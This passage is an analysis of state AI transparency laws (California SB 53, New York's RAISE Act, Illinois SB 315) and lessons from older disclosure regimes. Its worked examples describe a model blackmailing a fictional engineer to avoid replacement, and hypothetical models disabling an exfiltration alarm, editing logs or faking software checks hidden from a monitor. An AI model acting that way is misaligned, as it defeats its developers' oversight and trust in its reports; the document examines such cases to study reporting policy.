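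Finally, someone has to be able to check the reports. Grossman's buyers can count the apples, but a customer reading a system card usually can't repeat the developer's tests, least of all on early versions that the company never released. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes find out what a firm knows, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, and that a private auditor without these powers cannot certify that a firm knows nothing. The state's powers help it discover results that a company has hidden, but they do less to show whether the company's tests were any good, which someone would have to judge by examining the tests themselves. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, and the committee's staff listed their removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

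### The objections of 2025

In a joint letter, the business groups California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to how the bill determined which developers it covered. They wanted it to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They wrote that small companies could build models as capable and risky as those of large ones, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also quoted the California Report, which warned that thresholds based on a developer's size "may inadvertently ignore key players". The report also said that such thresholds could cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

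Supporters had several replies. Anthropic defended the exemption for smaller companies, arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The committee's staff pointed to the bill's two levels of duty, under which a developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. From 2027, the California Department of Technology will also advise legislators each year on whether to update the definitions, and it may suggest criteria based on what models can do.

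These replies only partly answer the objection. The basic report covers things like a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and need not assess catastrophic risk. A developer below the computing threshold does not have to file a report at all, however capable its model is. The staff noted that, as training becomes more efficient, building a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less computing power.

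The gap is more serious for public safety than for fair competition. In the two-developer example, the silent company gains by taking customers from the honest one. If a small company takes enough customers to push its revenue past $500 million, the fuller duties apply to it from the following year. The bill also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid these duties by moving its models to a small subsidiary. A small developer with a dangerous model could still do great harm, but it would be less likely to put heavy commercial pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI to disclose less.

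The letter's request for wider coverage would have helped to level the field, but the groups' other requests would have weakened enforcement and made it easier to cheat. They asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. If correcting a violation cancelled the penalty, developer A could hide its finding and publish only if the state noticed, so its expected fine would fall from 0.2 to zero.

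Another objection concerns Anthropic's motives. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A company that already publishes long system cards gives up little by supporting a law that requires shorter ones, while a less open rival might have to change its practices. A related charge, that stricter rules protect established companies from new ones, became more prominent in later debates.

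Suppose company A in the example is known for caution, so that it gains 0.5 by publishing alone instead of losing 6. It will then publish even if B does not. B still prefers silence, so without a law A gets 0.5 and B gets 2. A mandate would give each company 1, so A would gain 0.5 and support it, while B would lose 1 and oppose it. Together the two companies would be 0.5 worse off. The case for the mandate then has to rest on how much everyone else benefits from learning what B found.

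Anthropic's endorsement fits this version of the example as well as the original, so it is weak evidence that candor was doing the company much harm. It doesn't show that the argument is wrong either, since a company can gain from a law that also benefits the public. And SB 53 did impose some new burdens on Anthropic. The company would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it used internally. It would also find it harder to reduce its disclosures later if competition gave it a reason to.

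The objection is stronger when applied to what the law requires. SB 53 lets developers use a system card as a transparency report, and it encourages but does not require them to match or exceed the industry's best practices. A rival could comply with a much less detailed card than Anthropic's and still have the advantage that the mandate was supposed to remove.

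## What earlier disclosure laws did in other industries

SB 53's duties began for every large developer on the same day, so researchers cannot compare developers that must report with similar ones that do not have to. The law's record is also less than a year old. Older disclosure laws have longer records, and some took effect at different times in neighboring places, which makes their effects easier to isolate. The best-studied of these older laws concerns restaurant kitchens.

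### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. County inspectors already scored every restaurant out of 100. For example, they took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. Starting on January 16, 1998, each inspection ended with a card for customers to see. The card showed an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, and the score itself for anything lower.

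Each of the county's 88 self-governing cities could decide whether to make its restaurants display the card. In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants received the same inspections and cards, but owners chose whether to post them. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used these differences to compare mandatory with voluntary posting. It combined inspection results and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions across California.

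| Change after the cards arrived | Posting mandatory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | −20% | −13% |

Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Under mandatory posting, B restaurants gained only 0.7 percent in revenue and C restaurants lost 1 percent, so customers were evidently reading the cards. Under voluntary posting, the three grades did about equally well. Jin and Leslie suspect that news coverage had stressed the mandate, and that customers took a missing card to mean the restaurant had not yet been inspected. A restaurant with a B could pass for an A by not posting its card, much as Dye's theory of silent managers predicts.

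As the columns show, inspection scores rose almost as much where posting was optional as where it was mandatory, which makes it hard to credit the mandate. Jin and Leslie warn that owners in the optional cities may have cleaned up early because they expected a mandate, and most of those cities did adopt one within the year. Voluntary posting in Los Angeles also left restaurant owners much less freedom than voluntary system cards leave AI developers. The county had already inspected the kitchen and put the result in a standard form, so the owner chose only whether to display it, whereas AI developers also control the testing.

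Under both systems, scores clustered at exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Higher scores could reflect more lenient inspectors as well as cleaner kitchens, so the economists used hospital admissions to separate the two effects.

### The dispute over illness

The 20 percent fall in admissions became the study's most famous number. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had adopted restaurant grading since the original study was published. Officials or commentators had cited the fall in admissions in 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified. The finding did not hold up when they tested it against 26 years of hospital data, compared with the five years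 used in the original study.

A salmonella outbreak hit Southern California in the early 1990s, apparently in large part because of contamination at a single egg ranch, and peaked around 1994. Jin and Leslie's data begin in 1995, when cases were already falling across the region. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. As a result, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the restaurant grade cards. In neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles.

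Ho and colleagues reran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found roughly the same benefit there. When they used those counties as the comparison group for Los Angeles and corrected a flaw in the model, the benefit disappeared.

The difference between mandatory and voluntary posting was doubtful even before this correction. Jin and Leslie got 13 percent for voluntary posting by including a rise in digestive illnesses unrelated to food, which they presumed was a coincidence. Ho and colleagues argue that the estimate should exclude this rise. Without it, the original model gives about 20 percent for both kinds of posting.

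In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this unlikely in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and a benefit that spread from Los Angeles should have appeared there first and most strongly. In the model, the benefit instead appeared everywhere at once, within the first quarter of 1998.

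The critics' argument is stronger, and the 20 percent figure can't be treated as an established effect of disclosure. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. But the illness data were the main evidence that restaurants really were cleaner, so that conclusion is now weaker.

New York City offers some independent support. It began requiring restaurants to post letter grades in their windows in 2010, while the rest of New York State had no such policy. Healio (2018) reported that two University of Minnesota researchers, Firestone and Hedberg, linked posting to a 5.3 percent decline in salmonella infections. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), 35 percent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. Like the Los Angeles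 study, Firestone and Hedberg's study compares one city with the rest of its state, so a local change in the food supply could also distort its results.

A random rollout would guard against that. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) describes how King County, which includes Seattle, introduced its food safety ratings in stages so that researchers could compare areas with and without them. Legislators could phase in a reporting law for AI developers the same way, but the comparison would be crude because there are so few large developers.

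### Who posts a grade, and who reads it

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced restaurant inspection grades in 2011 and let restaurants keep them private. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, but the best A restaurants also disclosed less often than weaker A restaurants. Part of the researchers' explanation is that a restaurant with a strong reputation can show confidence by not advertising its grade. If some AI developers behave this way, a thin system card is an even poorer guide to what its developer found.

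The effect of disclosure also depends on how the information is presented. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied San Francisco restaurants whose hygiene scores were already public. It found that showing the scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with higher-scoring ones. A plain warning on the pages of the worst performers cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

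A simple grade is only as reliable as the inspections behind it. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, summarizing that research, reports inflated grades in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. The difference between an A and a B may therefore partly reflect who did the inspection.

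### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American rules on automated vehicles are closer to incident reporting for AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order requiring carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both driverless systems and driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises.

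In June 2022, NHTSA published its first count of crashes involving driver assistance systems. It listed 392 crashes over about ten months, of which Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. Tesla had many cars on the road with such systems, and those cars can send crash data to the company automatically. A carmaker whose cars don't do this may hear of a crash only if a customer, the police or a lawyer gets in touch. NHTSA warned that companies' access to crash data varied, and that it had not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove.

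Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that meet the definition. One detects 90 of them through its data connection, and the other learns of 20. If both report every crash they know about, the first company appears more than four times as dangerous. Under the mandate, a company no longer looks worse for being open about the crashes it knows of, but it still looks worse for detecting more of them. An AI developer that monitors its models closely could face the same problem under any law that counts incidents.

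The public reports also differ in how much they explain. Companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, the conditions the system is meant to operate in, and the written account of the crash. In the files published through 2025, Tesla routinely withheld these accounts, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, generally left them readable. Waymo's accounts let readers learn what a vehicle had been doing when it was hit from behind at a traffic light, but they also gave critics more to quote. Readers could learn much less about who was at fault from a Tesla report with the same basic entries.

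NHTSA has amended the order several times. Changes that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and exempted minor driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. They also removed the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. The changes made reporting less burdensome, but a lower crash count after that date may reflect the new definition instead of safer cars.

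The order applied to the whole industry from the start, so there is no good comparison group, and the raw counts cannot show whether reporting made vehicles safer. The order has still been useful to the regulator. In October 2024, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after identifying four reported crashes in poor visibility. Regulators can do more with an incomplete report than customers can because they can demand the missing details.

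### Risk factors in company filings

Since December 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Prospectuses such as Anthropic's include a similar section. The risks are supposed to be specific to the company, but the rule sets no common measure, and each company writes its own description.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The reports had become longer, more repetitive and less specific, with more boilerplate. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the added length. The study describes a trend and has no comparison group of similar companies without the rule, but the link to new requirements is clear.

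The text still contained useful information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing greater risk wrote more about it, and that the kind of risk they faced shaped what they emphasized. Investors also appeared to use the information. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies named specifics such as people, places and amounts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors. These are correlations, since companies choose how specific to be, but they suggest that requiring free-form text can produce both useful details and padding in the same document.

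Companies pad their risk disclosures partly because investors can sue over a risk that was left out, while an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. In 2020 the SEC told companies to put generic risks at the end under their own heading, and to add a summary of no more than two pages if the risk section ran past 15 pages. AI developers could pad misbehavior reports in the same way, with statements such as "Our models may sometimes act in unintended ways", which would be true of every developer and so wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

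### The tobacco comparison

The California Report used tobacco to show what can happen when companies keep their own research private. By the 1950s outside studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the manufacturers' internal research confirmed the harm, but in public the companies stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues write that the companies had lobbied for this line instead of a stronger warning, and that weak federal regulation then overrode states' attempts to do more.

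The tobacco companies' internal evidence came out through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and the payments over the first 25 years came to an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that being open about safety could protect AI developers from lawsuits, at least where somebody independent has checked their claims. This is a fair reply to the worry that a frank system card helps plaintiffs, because concealment eventually cost the tobacco companies far more than a warning would have. But that took more than 40 years, and an executive worried about next quarter's sales might still choose not to disclose.

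The comparison supports only the narrow point that a company with private knowledge of a danger may mislead the public about it, and that a short mandatory warning will not stop it. It offers little evidence of how well a law like SB 53 would work, because the tobacco companies never had a duty to publish their internal findings as they made them. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They add that smokers can reduce their own risk by quitting, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. Anthropic and OpenAI also made voluntary disclosures, which is close to the opposite of what the tobacco companies did.

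### Nutrition labels and AI training data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from older disclosure mandates to AI, but it concerns laws on disclosing training data, not misbehavior. It identifies three fallacies in such laws. Its main American example is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. Daniel Ho, who led the re-examination of the Los Angeles study, co-wrote the paper, so some of the skepticism about restaurant grades and about AI disclosure comes from the same scholar.

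One fallacy is a mismatch between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose, called the specification gap. AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its training data include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their medical history would need a way to search the data, which the law does not provide. The gap widened during drafting when legislators, after industry groups objected, required "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description".

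The enforcement gap is the lack of any means to make companies meet a disclosure duty. Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues point out that American regulators rarely check them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions for misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The general consumer law that would probably apply has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted work may face a much larger lawsuit, so disclosing little can cost it less.

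Even an accurate, well-enforced disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand the information, or every product on the market may have the same fault. Companies may also comply in an unhelpful way. When American food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for overreporting it than for underreporting it. This left people with sesame allergies fewer foods to choose from.

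The first filings under AB 2013 followed the pattern of minimal text. OpenAI posted a short, general document, and Google published a brief statement covering its generative AI services from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of these three documents was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. The law got three large developers to publish something, but it did not make their disclosures comparable. A fourth developer, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law as a threat to its trade secrets.

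Misbehavior may be easier to verify than training data. An outsider usually cannot tell from a model's answers whether its developer licensed a particular book, but they can repeat a test for deception if they have access to the same model and a full description of the test.

### Measures, inspectors and readable results

| Mandate | Common measure | Outside check | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
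| Los Angeles grades | Score out of 100 | County inspects every restaurant | One letter |
| Vehicle crash reports | Common definition, no rate per mile | Regulator can investigate | Data files, partly redacted |
| Risk factors | None | Mostly lawsuits after the fact | Many pages of text |
| Nutrition labels | Standard quantities | Few checks | A standard panel |
| AB 2013 | None | No agency named | A summary in any format |

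The strongest evidence of a change in behavior comes from the restaurants, which had a common score, an outside inspector and a result that customers could read from the sidewalk. Because they had all three at once, the Los Angeles study cannot show which mattered most. The other cases help a little with that question. Nutrition labels have standard quantities and a familiar layout, yet many were still wrong when somebody checked, which suggests that a standard format cannot replace inspection. Customers reacted more strongly once inspection results were easier to see on Yelp, though the inspections themselves had not changed. Companies wrote the thinnest or most padded disclosures for risk factors and AB 2013, where they used their own text and had no common measure.

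The restaurants had the common measure and outside checks that supporters of a level playing field want for AI. Even so, many scores were exactly 90, which shows that scores can bunch at a cutoff when a lot depends on it.

Restaurants in Los Angeles responded quickly. The improvement in their scores reached its full size by the second quarter of 1998, less than six months after the first cards went up. Owners could fix a dirty kitchen in days. Developers may need much longer to fix a deceptive model, but they should be able to publish the result of a test they have already run as quickly as a restaurant could post a card.

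## What the laws of 2025 and 2026 require developers to report

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law applies its most extensive duties to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their duties concern catastrophic risk rather than misbehavior as such, so the law covers a model's lies and threats only when they bear on that risk.

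The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. If an unsupervised model tricked 1,000 people into handing over $10,000 each, that would be theft by false pretense, which the act names, but the $10 million loss would be a hundredth of the amount in the definition.

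SB 53 is deliberately narrow. An earlier bill by Senator Wiener, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool.

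### Frameworks and transparency reports

Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The company chooses its own thresholds and tests. It must comply with the published framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

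A developer must issue a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers need to list only seven basic items, such as the release date. A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow the framework. A developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, or for one that it shares with outsiders mainly for evaluation.

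Developers can comply with the act by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", so companies that already published system cards did not have to write a separate report. The act also gave legal standing to system cards, whose contents companies had always decided for themselves, and added only a short list of things the cards must contain.

Under the next sentence of the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports. Suppose developer A publishes a 150-page system card, with a chapter on deception and how often the model lied in each test. Developer B publishes the seven basic items and four one-paragraph summaries. Both have complied if B's summaries are accurate. The legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but this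 clause lets each company decide, as before, what to report beyond the minimum.

A's extra pages may even increase its legal risk. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A company that writes more about these subjects makes more statements that the attorney general could challenge. The act makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake in a careful system card should be safe. An honest but mistaken "we found no sign of this" from a company that ran only a few tests may also be safe, as long as a court considers the company's confidence reasonable.

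Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Business groups objected to having to justify redactions and wanted the bill to exempt confidential information from disclosure altogether.

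### Incident reports and internal-use summaries

The other half of SB 53 concerns reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. Developers have to tell it about critical safety incidents, which are of four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
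- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

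Only deception can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm, and the model must deceive its developer. The bookkeeper's model that invented invoice totals would not qualify, even if it misled many users, because it did not interfere with its developer's controls.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES must review only the developers' reports.

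Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. A company that makes no such assessment has nothing to summarize. The summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, often with more access to sensitive systems than any customer would give it.

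Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES will give the governor and legislature an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office or the attorney general may also pass individual incident reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

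The attorney general enforces the act and can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, prohibited false statements and failures to follow the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic report and report incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that don't.

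### What the bill lost between July and September 2025

SB 53 would have covered more misbehavior if it had passed in its July form. In their analysis for the July 16 hearing, the committee's staff described amendments that Wiener had accepted, most of which made the bill stricter. Their September analysis lists what legislators then removed or narrowed to meet opponents' concerns.

| Provision | July 2025 version | Final law |
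|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
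| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

The changes to the definition of an incident have the most direct effect on whether misbehavior must be reported. Under the July version, a developer that caught its model subverting its monitoring only had to ask whether a test had been designed to produce that behavior. Under the final law, it must also judge whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and companies can reasonably disagree about that. Removing the words about property damage began to matter in the summer of 2026,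 when models broke into outside organizations' computer systems without physically hurting anyone.

The public reports also became less detailed in ways the table omits. The July version required a developer to explain why its evidence supported its conclusions and why it had decided to release the model. The developer also had to disclose how much access outside testers got before release, whether they were independent and how it had restricted what they could say. Its safety protocol, the forerunner of the framework, had to state how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The final law requires only summaries and a statement of how far outside evaluators took part. A reader of a July-style report could have distinguished a test by an independent group with weeks of access from one by a contractor with two days of access and a confidentiality agreement. Contractors also lost their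 whistleblower protection, so a hired tester who sees a developer conceal a result has less protection under the act than the developer's own safety staff.

The audits would have tested whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. In July, the staff defended the audits by comparing a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. The public would have learned little from the results, because the auditor would have sent the attorney general only a high-level summary, and the attorney general would have published anonymized information about the audits once a year.

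The cut in the maximum penalty was smaller than it looks, because the July version reserved its $10 million maximum for a developer that had knowingly violated the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried a fine of up to $1 million. The limit was $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk and $10,000 for an unknowing one, and a developer that corrected a first unknowing violation within 30 days paid nothing.

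The final law is therefore tougher on the most likely kind of concealment. Suppose a developer knowingly leaves a required but embarrassing test result out of its transparency report, and the omission endangers nobody. If the state has a 20 percent chance of finding out, the highest expected fine is $200,000 under the final law, compared with $20,000 under the July version. The final law also has no grace period for corrections. The $10 million fine could have changed the calculation in the earlier two-developer example only for a company that had already committed a dangerous violation and was considering another.

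Legislators tightened a few other provisions too. The July version required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the final text also requires them to comply with those protocols. It extends the basic report and the duty to report incidents to frontier developers of any size, whereas the July version exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less.

### A blackmail result from a designed test

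Two hypothetical cases show how these provisions work together. In the first, a large developer runs a test similar to Anthropic's blackmail test on a new model before release, and the model threatens the fictional engineer in most runs.

The developer does not have to report this behavior to Cal OES as an incident, because its testers designed the scenario to bring it out. The exception for such evaluations applies no matter how badly or how often the model misbehaves.

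The company's framework determines whether the result has to appear in the transparency report. The act lists extortion and evading control as dangerous conduct, so a framework could well include a blackmail test in its assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case the company must publish a summary of the assessment and its results when it releases the model, and customers, journalists and rivals can read it. But the summary need not include how often the model resorted to blackmail. The company might write that "in some artificial scenarios the model acted to prevent its replacement", and a reader could not tell whether this happened in 2 percent of runs or 84 percent.

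If the framework does not call for the test, the company can keep the result private. A developer that considers blackmail a question of character rather than catastrophic risk may put such tests in a separate research program and never mention them, as long as its public statements about catastrophic risk are not misleading without the result. Anthropic chose to publish its blackmail finding in 2025, and under SB 53 another developer with the same finding might still be free to withhold it.

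### A model that deceives its developer at work

In the other case, a company's engineers use an unreleased frontier model to maintain the company's software. The model switches off an alarm that detects large transfers of data out of the company, then edits a log to hide what it did. No one has been testing for deception, but an engineer notices a week later.

This looks like a critical safety incident. The model deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring during ordinary work. The alarm would have warned the company if someone, or the model, had copied the weights, so the company would find it hard to argue that the risk of losing control had not materially increased. The company has 15 days to report the incident to Cal OES. The public and the company's rivals would not see the report, though the state could include the incident in the total in its annual summary. Legislators might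 learn the company's name if Cal OES decided to send them the report.

A small change to the facts removes the duty. Suppose the model instead fakes the results of a routine software check because the real check keeps failing, and hides this from the program monitoring its work. It has again deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring, but the company could reasonably decide that a faked software check had no bearing on catastrophe. The company would then not have to file an incident report, though the July version of the bill would have required one. If it took the episode into account in an assessment of internal risks, it might mention the episode in a quarterly summary to Cal OES. It would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model.

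The company first judges whether an event must be reported, so Cal OES may never hear of one that the company considers too minor. The main check on this judgment is that employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law, and the company may not retaliate. This helps only if one of these employees knows what happened and disagrees with the company's decision.

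Under SB 53, the public is more likely to learn that a model blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test than that a model disabled a real alarm. This is because the test result may appear in a system card, while the report about the alarm is confidential.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The original bill was much tougher on paper. It gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

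Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original with a text close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

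The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, uses California's revenue and computing thresholds and defines the same four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. It also allows a system card to serve as the transparency report and exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's public records law.

New York kept the 72-hour deadline, and the period starts earlier than California's. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that is still investigating might argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York's 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In the case of the disabled alarm, this could be the afternoon when the engineer found the edited log. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

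New York's public documents could also be fuller, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's only has to describe how the developer approaches it. New York's law leaves out the sentence that encourages better disclosure without requiring it. The largest difference is in administration. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive the reports, and large developers will pay for its work. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. California gave Cal OES no comparable power over what developers must report, so New York is better placed to make reports more uniform later.

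### Illinois and its published audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The disclosure duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

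The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four incident definitions, including the exception for designed tests. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, an aggregator's summary, puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation.

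The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. It can read unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois goes further than the provision California dropped, which would have started two years later and kept each company's audit from the public.

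An Illinois audit could catch developer B if B promised a deception test in its framework but never ran it, or ran it but left the result out of the required summary. The audit is less likely to help if B never promised the test. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass easily. A more ambitious framework contains more promises that a developer could break, and the developer must publish the auditor's account of any material failures.

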